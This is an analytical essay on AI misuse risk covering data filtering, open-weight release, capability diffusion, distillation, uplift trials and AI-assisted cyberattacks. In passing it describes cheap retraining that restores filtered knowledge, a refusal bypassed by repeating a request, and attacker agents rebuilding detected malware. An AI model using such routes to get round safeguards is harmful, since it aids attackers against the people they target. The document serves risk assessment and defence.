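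Neither study could show how Evo 2 would have performed if its developers had left viruses in its training data. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, made that comparison with protein models, which they trained with and without viral data at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, skill at predicting mutations in viral proteins improved only 36% as much with filtering as without it, while skill with other proteins improved 99% as much.

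Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. But biological models are usually small, and most of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering biological models slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It also says that coding agents change the risk partly because language models can help remove such safeguards. Someone who lacks the skill to retrain a model can increasingly have an agent do it.

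The same experiments also had a more hopeful result. Maiwald and colleagues' models needed data from a particular family of viruses to perform well on that family, and Wei and colleagues saw little transfer between distant relatives. If institutions restricted access to new sequence data on the most dangerous families, a filtered model would be harder to restore, though this can't help with sequences that are already public.

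### Why release weights at all

The work described above is an argument for open release. Dombrowski and colleagues, Black and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues could find weaknesses in other people's models without permission because the weights were public. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study how a model that lacks knowledge differs internally from one whose training has only suppressed it.

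Open weights also give users access that doesn't depend on decisions made elsewhere. During the recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost the model for almost three weeks. A hospital or software maintainer running a downloaded model would have had no such interruption. Defenders who don't qualify for a vetted programme, or who live in a country it doesn't cover, can still run an open model on their own code.

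Black and colleagues note that filtering out knowledge of viruses also makes a model less useful for designing vaccines, though a legitimate laboratory can restore the ability as cheaply as an attacker can. *Position* raises the wider concern that filtering publicly available data can shape other models trained on it without their developers' knowledge.

Open models are dependable because their release is permanent, but that permanence is also the main risk. Developers therefore have to judge beforehand what other people could turn the model into, which testing the unmodified model doesn't show.

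Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as its researchers could make it in biology and another in cybersecurity. Wei and colleagues describe this method as a stress test of how much a model can gain from fine-tuning with an adequate budget. The results fell short of o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time that the company rated below its "High" level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss may have added slightly to what other open models could already do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

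This is a much more demanding test than measuring refusals, since few attackers have OpenAI's engineers or computers. But it shows only what those engineers managed in 2025, and better training methods and scaffolds may later get more out of the same weights. The comparison with existing models also has a weakness, because a series of small additions can amount to a large one if every developer has to show only that its model adds little to what is already public.

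### When there is nothing separate to remove

The filtering experiments all removed a body of knowledge, such as medicine, virology or the sequences of viruses. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked. Precise facts come from a small share of documents, and a model that hasn't read those documents can't easily work the facts out. Filtering is less reliable for habits. When other researchers filtered toxic language out of training data, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to recognise such language to avoid it.

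Skill at attacking software is harder to remove than either, because it can come from general programming ability, as it did in Claude Mythos Preview. If a developer deleted published exploits and hacking guides from the training data, the model would know fewer ready-made techniques. But it could still use a technique supplied in the request, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did with biological information.

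None of these studies tried to filter attack skills out of a strong coding model. In the experiment that provides the closest evidence, Maiwald and colleagues further trained a filtered protein model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. The average correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of viral mutations rose from 0.14 to 0.21, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The filter had therefore removed some general skill with proteins, which the model could relearn from permitted data.

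Filtering training data can make hazardous facts harder to recover, especially for attackers who lack the right text or the skill to retrain a model. But nearly all data about software is permitted, so a developer who wants the same protection against cyberattacks would have to publish a model that is worse at programming or keep the weights private.

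## How capability spreads from restricted systems to unrestricted ones

A developer that keeps its weights private and protects its service well still restricts only its own model. If somebody else offers the same capability without safeguards, attackers can use that model instead. Such a model can appear when training one of that strength becomes affordable, when a developer publishes the weights of a model that matches the restricted one, or when somebody trains a new model on the restricted one's answers.

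### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Training a program to recognise the pictures in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes falls like this to chips that deliver more computation per dollar and new training methods that need less computation. For AI chips, computation per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The computation needed for the picture test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

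The first gain cuts the cost of training by a factor of about 1.4 each year and the second by about 2.5, which multiply to roughly 3.6. The fall from $1,000 to $5 happened at a similar rate. There is less evidence for language models, but it is consistent with this trend. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

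If a capability first costs C and the cost falls by a factor of k each year, it costs C/kᵗ after t years. An actor with a budget of B can afford it once C/kᵗ has fallen to B, which takes

T = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the first model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train, that this cost falls to a third each year, and that a criminal group has $1 million. The time T until the group can afford to train such a model is ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years.

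| Invented case | Years until the group has the capability |
|---|---|
| Budget of $1 million, cost falls threefold a year | 4.2 |
| Budget of $100,000 instead | 6.3 |
| Cost falls tenfold a year instead | 2.0 |
| Another developer publishes equally capable weights after six months | 0.5 |

An attacker with a tenth of the money waits only about two years longer. After an open release, the budget hardly matters, because the attacker pays only to run the model. Theft of the weights would shorten the wait in the same way. The formula therefore gives the longest time a restriction is likely to last, and a single open release can make that time much shorter.

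Some of the formula's assumptions make the wait look too short. It counts only computing, though a developer also needs skilled engineers and data. It also assumes that everyone benefits from better training methods, but Pilz and colleagues note that the leading companies have largely stopped publishing theirs. For some specialised tools, however, there may be no wait. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, a model from the same year.

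Falling training costs let small groups reproduce old models, but they also let rich companies train better ones, so the richest developers can stay ahead even as the abilities they developed first spread to others. But an attacker doesn't need the best model. A model that can help a novice attack a power grid remains just as useful for that purpose after a stronger one appears.

### How far behind open-weight models are

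In late 2025 AISI estimated the general lag between open and proprietary models at four to eight months. The lower figure comes from Artificial Analysis' index of standard tests, and the higher one, which is an upper bound, from METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. AISI suggests the figures may differ because developers who trail the leaders tune their models more heavily to popular tests, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. If the second explanation is right, the higher figure is the better estimate of the lag for cyberattacks that take many steps.

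AISI's own cyber tests fit that pattern. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, with older proprietary models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated company networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

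The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. The DeepSeek model occasionally refused a short task, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably understated their ability slightly.

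Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. The leading models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest models did so six and seven times.

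Moonshot's next model closed much of that gap. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one network in three of ten attempts, compared with two for Mythos 5. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests, and each successful attack cost about $42.

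The networks had no human defenders, and neither model could take over Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved in every run. Still, anyone can now download a model with roughly the cyber ability that Anthropic gave only to vetted users in June. This came five months after the release of Mythos 5 and seven months after Anthropic announced the similarly capable Mythos Preview in April.

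Other researchers have estimated the lag in different ways. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on task length. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days from when a proprietary model achieves a score to when an open-weight model first reaches it.

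| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, late 2025 | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026, Amazon Ergo | General ability | 177 days |

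The lag seems to be somewhat longer in cybersecurity than in general ability, but no estimate exceeds eight months. In the invented example, a group with $1 million would have to wait more than four years before it could afford to train the model. For language models, then, the release decisions of a few companies affect the spread of capability far more than the falling cost of training does.

The lag may not last. Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for proprietary models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But they have often narrowed the gap before a new proprietary model widened it again. AISI expects the lag to depend on access to computing power and data, and on whether the companies behind the leading open models keep publishing them. If those companies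 stopped, the lag could grow from months to years.

### Learning from a restricted model's answers

Companies routinely use distillation, or training one model on another's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation doesn't require access to the first model's weights, so a competitor can do the same with any model the public can query, gaining some of the benefit of expensive research by paying for the answers.

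In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of distilling Claude on a larger scale than Anthropic had seen before. In a letter to US senators, it alleged that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used about 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could easily match over the same period, so no single account would necessarily have stood out.

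Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes a rebuttal from Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used technique and attributed the accusation to American anxiety about losing technological dominance. His point about the technique is fair, but it doesn't address the alleged fake accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders can't inspect its account records. It had made a similar complaint in February, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts.

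Even if the accusations are true, they do not show how much dangerous ability a model gained from the copied answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may have gained little. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to improve the model. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at writing exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced questions about attacks, so a collection of Fable's answers would contain few on that subject. If this explanation is right, restrictions on a model's answers also limit what competitors can learn from it.

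Little of Kimi K3 probably came from Fable, because the public could use Fable only for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. If a lack of answers about attacks held Moonshot back, the delay was short, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks a few months later. Fable's filtered answers may also be enough to teach a model to carry out attacks, because much of that skill comes from general programming ability and Fable answers most programming questions freely.

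A restricted model can contribute to harm even if no one trains another model on its answers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, found that a restricted strong model and an unrestricted weak one can together do harm that neither does alone. This danger presumably grows with the strong model's ability. A developer that tests only its own model will therefore underestimate the harm that releasing it makes possible.

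### What the delay is worth

If dangerous capabilities spread within months or years, restrictions can delay misuse but not prevent it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that policymakers should accept this and make good use of the delay. She disputes the idea that governments can keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and requiring safeguards.

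Toner estimates that an AI capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls never faced this problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes them as enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

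Toner instead proposes using the adaptation buffer to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Pilz and colleagues had earlier called much the same interval a critical period. During it, governments could help the operators of essential services rework their security, or make sure defensive software includes the best models' abilities before attackers get them. Against biological attacks, they could tighten the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field. Much of this work needs no AI, so it doesn't depend on defenders having the better model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions on what AI systems can do.

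The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country needs twelve months of steady work to secure its hospitals' computers, and that unrestricted systems gain the capability to attack them five months after restricted systems do. Attackers then get the capability when about 42% of hospitals are secure. A restriction that adds three months raises this to about 67%. The extra months don't help if nobody has started the work, or if the work takes only four months and is finished before attackers get the capability.

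Defenders also lose time if they hear about a capability late. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers may not notice everything a new model can do, and want governments to require thorough testing and the sharing of results. If open-weight models are five months behind restricted ones and a developer takes three months to discover and report a dangerous ability, defenders have two months left to prepare. Toner therefore wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities as well as modest delays to open releases. Trials that measure how much a model helps people with weapons-related work can give defenders a warning before the ability is fully developed.

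Biology is the hardest case for this approach. Pilz and colleagues doubt that leading developers can always use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly weaker one. They think governments may have to limit the spread of the capability itself where attackers have such an advantage. A supporter of lasting restrictions could add that a few months' preparation is a poor substitute for prevention when one attack might kill millions. That is a strong argument for delaying such releases as long as possible, but it doesn't make lasting control any easier. Biological models are often small, and controls on them would have to become more intrusive as costs fell.

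### Shorter buffers

The faster AI improves, the less time defenders may have. In the invented example, the wait is 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold each year, but 2 years if it falls tenfold. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too difficult. Several new threats could arrive at once, and someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

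The lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity shrank between 2025 and July 2026, but by December AISI judged that it had broadly held steady since July. When capabilities grow faster, a steady lag can still leave defenders worse off, because they have the same time to prepare for a bigger jump in what attackers can do. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months, the leading models can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as models L months behind can. For a six-month lag, this ratio is 1.7 using AISI's earlier estimate that the length of cyber tasks doubles every eight months, and 2.4 using its later estimate of 4.7 months.

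Toner replies that a short buffer makes preparation more urgent but does not make permanent control feasible. She does not promise that preparation will be enough, and says she would not like society's chances if progress were very fast. She also finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own position. In practice, then, the two sides disagree about how long a delay is justified, given the burden on legitimate users.

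Her reply is a sound argument against indefinite restriction, but it leaves open whether defenders can speed up as much as attackers. By November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, open-source maintainers had patched few of the flaws that Project Glasswing had reported to them. For open-source software, paying more people to write and check patches would probably do more good than restricting access for another month.

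## Whether access to capability becomes actual harm

An attacker who has downloaded an unrestricted model, or jailbroken a hosted one, still has to carry out the attack. Each gain in capability brings more would-be attackers closer to success if most of them lack expert knowledge, but may change little if they mostly lack other things.

Making a biological weapon takes much more than access to a capable AI system. An attacker needs biological material, chemicals and a suitably equipped place to work. The work requires practical skill and usually months of funding, and each purchase or accomplice adds to the risk of getting caught. Few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, few could make a pathogen, and hardly anyone belongs to both groups. AI adds most to the danger if it helps people who already want to kill on that scale become able to make a pathogen.

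### How much a bottleneck protects

Help with any stage of an attack can make a difference. People who doubt the danger often overlook this when they call materials or laboratory skill "the bottleneck". Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attacker has to get through four stages.

| Invented example | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a workable plan | 20% | 80% |
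| Obtains materials and equipment | 10% | 10% |
| Succeeds at the laboratory work | 5% | 7% |
| Escapes detection | 50% | 50% |
| Gets through all four | 0.05% | 0.28% |

The attack is still very unlikely to succeed, but its chance of success is more than five times what it was. A hard stage keeps the overall chance low, but improvement at another stage still raises it unless the hard stage is practically impossible.

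The table probably exaggerates the effect of AI, because it treats the stages as independent. People who can write a workable plan unaided have often worked in a laboratory, while those who need a model to write one mostly haven't. If these extra planners have only a 1% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work, the total with AI is 0.1%, which is twice the original figure instead of more than five times. AI's effect therefore depends heavily on how much it helps beginners with laboratory work as well as planning, and researchers have run trials of both.

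### Trials on paper and on screen

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol, or step-by-step experimental plan, for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Some used leading models and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The result appeared in a report on models released up to October 2025.

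Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so having 4.7 times the odds is different from being 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.2, which is a success rate of 54%. If only 5% had succeeded, the same odds ratio would give a success rate of about 20%.

Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports a similarly large benefit for biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had been scored on four of the sets, and the novices with LLMs beat them on three.

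The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that a more practised user could have got better results from them. It also shows a limit of the method, because a novice in a test like this can score well just by passing on the model's answer, and the score then mostly measures the model.

### A trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well their safeguards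 worked.

The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

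Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI. No single task showed a statistically significant difference either. Growing human cells came closest, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task.

| Trial | What participants did | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
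|---|---|---|
| AISI | Wrote a laboratory plan | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Zhang | Solved biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed three laboratory tasks | 0.79 times as likely to finish (0.24 to 2.62) |

There were signs of a smaller benefit. Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

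### Why the laboratory gave a different answer

A written task requires only a good enough plan, while laboratory work also requires a person to avoid contamination and judge by eye whether cells look healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the hard part was seeing how to do something.

Beginners also struggle to tell good advice from bad. For one task, the models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but was about equally likely to request the right ones. An expert would have caught some of those errors and known what to ask next.

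Some participants may have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more use alone would have helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

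### What a null result from 2025 can show

The trial was too small to detect a modest effect, because far fewer people finished than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, so we can't conclude that the models made no difference.

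The laboratory result does count against a very large effect, though. If AI had multiplied the odds of success by 4.7 in the laboratory, as it did in AISI's trial, about 25% of the AI group would have finished, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. That would have been 19 people instead of four, and 3.8 times the internet group's rate, well above the 2.62 at the top of the laboratory trial's interval. So with mid-2025 models, most of the advantage that beginners had on paper seems to have disappeared in the laboratory.

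It is much less clear whether that still holds. The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Newer models do better on virology tests and make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back. Better answers wouldn't give anyone manual skill, so part of the obstacle should remain, but the trial can't show how large that part is.

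The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and more restrictive in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials, set anything up or hide what they were doing. The researchers had simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But a real group could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home, or recruit someone with training. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

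A trial of beginners is also weak evidence about skilled users, who are far fewer but can check a model's advice and aren't held back by a lack of laboratory skill. In ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes its 2025 models, including Opus 4, as well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says "we cannot make that same assurance" about its current models.

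### Attacks that have already happened

In cybersecurity, harm can be observed in real attacks rather than inferred from trials. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it had detected two months earlier, in which attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out intrusions with little human supervision. *Anthropic AI cyberattacks* (Kozlowskyj, 2025) reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including government agencies, banks, technology firms and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic suspected a state-sponsored group.

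Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this way of working had spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through what the agents had stolen.

One operator, whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it. Defenders used to slow attackers by learning to recognise their tools, but that works less well when replacing a tool takes hardly any labour.

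Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another operation, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

Anthropic calls these operations disrupted, but in several of them the attackers already had the data. The cases are therefore good evidence that access to a model can end in real harm, but poorer evidence of how much harm the model added. Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm an attacker does with AI and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers without AI. Both Russian intelligence and ShinyHunters are experienced at such operations, and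 criminals were already scanning the internet for weak systems before they had models.

The attackers in these operations used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which it attributes to their safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable was also public for only about two months of the period the report covers. The attackers did a lot of damage without the strongest models, so a company that reserves its best model for vetted users can't prevent this kind of harm unless it also safeguards its older models against misuse.

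### Blocked requests in biology

The biological cases are harder to interpret, because when a request is blocked, no one sees what would have followed. Anthropic blocked a grant application about the chikungunya virus, though it accepts that the research could "certainly" have helped to develop vaccines and treatments. The research could also have made the virus more dangerous.

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, took a grimmer view. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. If he is right, the people involved may already have had the laboratories, money and trained staff that a beginner lacks. But no one can establish a writer's intent from the text of a grant application.

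The newspaper also notes that earlier examples of biological misuse came mostly from research settings. The recorded cases in biology are therefore mostly demonstrations and attempts, while some of those in cybersecurity had victims.

### What developers' records leave out

Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was building offensive tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts did, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concludes that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill.

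The number of accounts doesn't show how many attacks took place, since one person may hold several accounts and some account holders will never have harmed anyone. The sample also includes only people Anthropic caught. Anthropic's September report is even more selective, because the company chose the most notable and novel cases, which it says aren't typical.

A developer sees only the use of its own hosted models. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one company's service is used in a fifth of all AI-assisted attacks and the company notices half of those. Its records then contain a tenth of the total. If it improves its detection and notices all the attacks that use its service, its count doubles even though attackers haven't changed what they do. Attackers who keep losing their accounts may also move to open-weight models, in which case the company's count falls while the attacks continue.

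Even on a hosted service, misuse can be hard to trace to the person responsible. One ShinyHunters operator stole an organisation's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Those requests would have appeared to come from a paying customer.

Outside investigators start from the victims, so they can find attacks that no developer noticed. But an investigator who finds malware on a server may be unable to tell whether a model helped write it, or which one. Developers know what their model contributed but often don't know what happened afterwards. A reliable count of AI-assisted attacks would therefore need developers to share their records and victims to share what they know about the damage.

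### When software is the whole task

Most of a cyberattack takes place on computers, so an agent that can plan one can often carry it out as well. The attacker still needs a target, somewhere to run the agent and usually a way to profit, but doesn't need the laboratory work required to turn a model's answer into a biological weapon.

Failure can also be less of a setback in hacking than in laboratory work. Suppose each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success. An agent that tries 200 computer systems has about a 98% chance of getting into at least one, while someone who can make only four attempts at a difficult experiment has about an 8% chance of success. An agent may also learn within seconds that an attempt has failed and change its approach, while a beginner in a laboratory may wait days to find out and never discover why. The same improvement in a model's advice therefore helps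 someone more if they can test it quickly and cheaply.

Laboratory automation could narrow this difference. Hong and colleagues note that their results may not apply once people connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. A user needs no manual dexterity to run a machine that follows written instructions, and the machine can send measurements back to the model. Biology would become more like programming for the experiments that such machines can handle.

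How dangerous that would be depends on who runs the machines. A company that runs experiments for customers can check who they are and what they have ordered, much as the developer of a hosted model can. An attacker could avoid those checks by buying the equipment, but would have to pay for it, install it and keep it running. Automation also doesn't supply a pathogen or restricted chemicals. It would weaken one of the obstacles in the earlier table, so preventing harm would depend more on controls on materials.

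### Predicting the first major attack

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. The paper works backward from a hypothetical attack to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have led to it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

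In an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper, one of the paper's four authors, defined a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds. Casper expects the attack to involve biology, chemistry or computer systems, and to come through either a poorly safeguarded hosted model or an open-weight one.

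A major attack that terrorists planned with a well-protected hosted model, or through a stolen account in a vetted programme, would count against Casper's expectation about the source. But somebody would have to rate the model's safeguards before the attack, perhaps by how much a jailbreak costs or how long experts need to find one. Otherwise people will be tempted to conclude from any attack through a hosted model that its safeguards were poor, and the prediction could never fail. Even with such ratings, the prediction is fairly likely to hold, since it covers every open-weight model and many of the hosted ones.

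His expectation about the method is more likely to be wrong. A group might use AI to plan a mass shooting or a bombing, which would fall outside all three fields. Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should give such conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. According to a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, the US government's testing agreements with the leading laboratories cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. There appear to be no plans to systematically measure how models respond to requests for help with an act of terrorism. In a pilot test, almost a third of the responses were rated as giving meaningful help with preparing one, but the test did not measure what anyone could have done with that help.

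The damage threshold makes a cyberattack more likely to be the first case, because an attack on computers could cause $1 billion in damage without injuring anyone. But most of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's report were espionage or extortion. If a criminal gang caused $1 billion in damage for money, it would be a disaster but would not test a prediction about terrorism.

### The case that the risk is overstated

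Many terrorism specialists expect AI to have less dramatic effects. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center argues that many of the threats anticipated from generative AI remain hypothetical and rest on worst-case speculation. It adds that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, mostly for propaganda and recruitment. It calls the likely result "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

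Lawson (2026) argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* that alarm about technological catastrophe in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing danger of Islamist terrorism, and that warnings about AI are repeating the mistake. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the West Point centre's journal, the anthrax letters of October 2001 strongly influenced President Bush and his war cabinet. The letters killed five people, far fewer than Casper's threshold, so a biological attack can change policy without causing mass casualties.

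Terrorists' preference for cheap and reliable tools is a good reason to doubt that they will soon take up virology, but a weaker reason to expect them to ignore AI, which is getting cheaper and easier to use every year. The Combating Terrorism Center's own history of terrorism begins partly with dynamite, which was new in 1867. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has already integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. Juelich also co-wrote the Belfer paper, but this example fits the sceptics' account at least as well, because the group is using AI for what it already does.

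The lack of a major attack so far does little to settle the argument. If the yearly chance of one were 5%, there would be about a 77% chance of going five years without one. Even at 20% a year, the chance would be about a third. The lack of an attack also doesn't test Casper's expectations, because they are about how the first major attack will happen and don't include a date.
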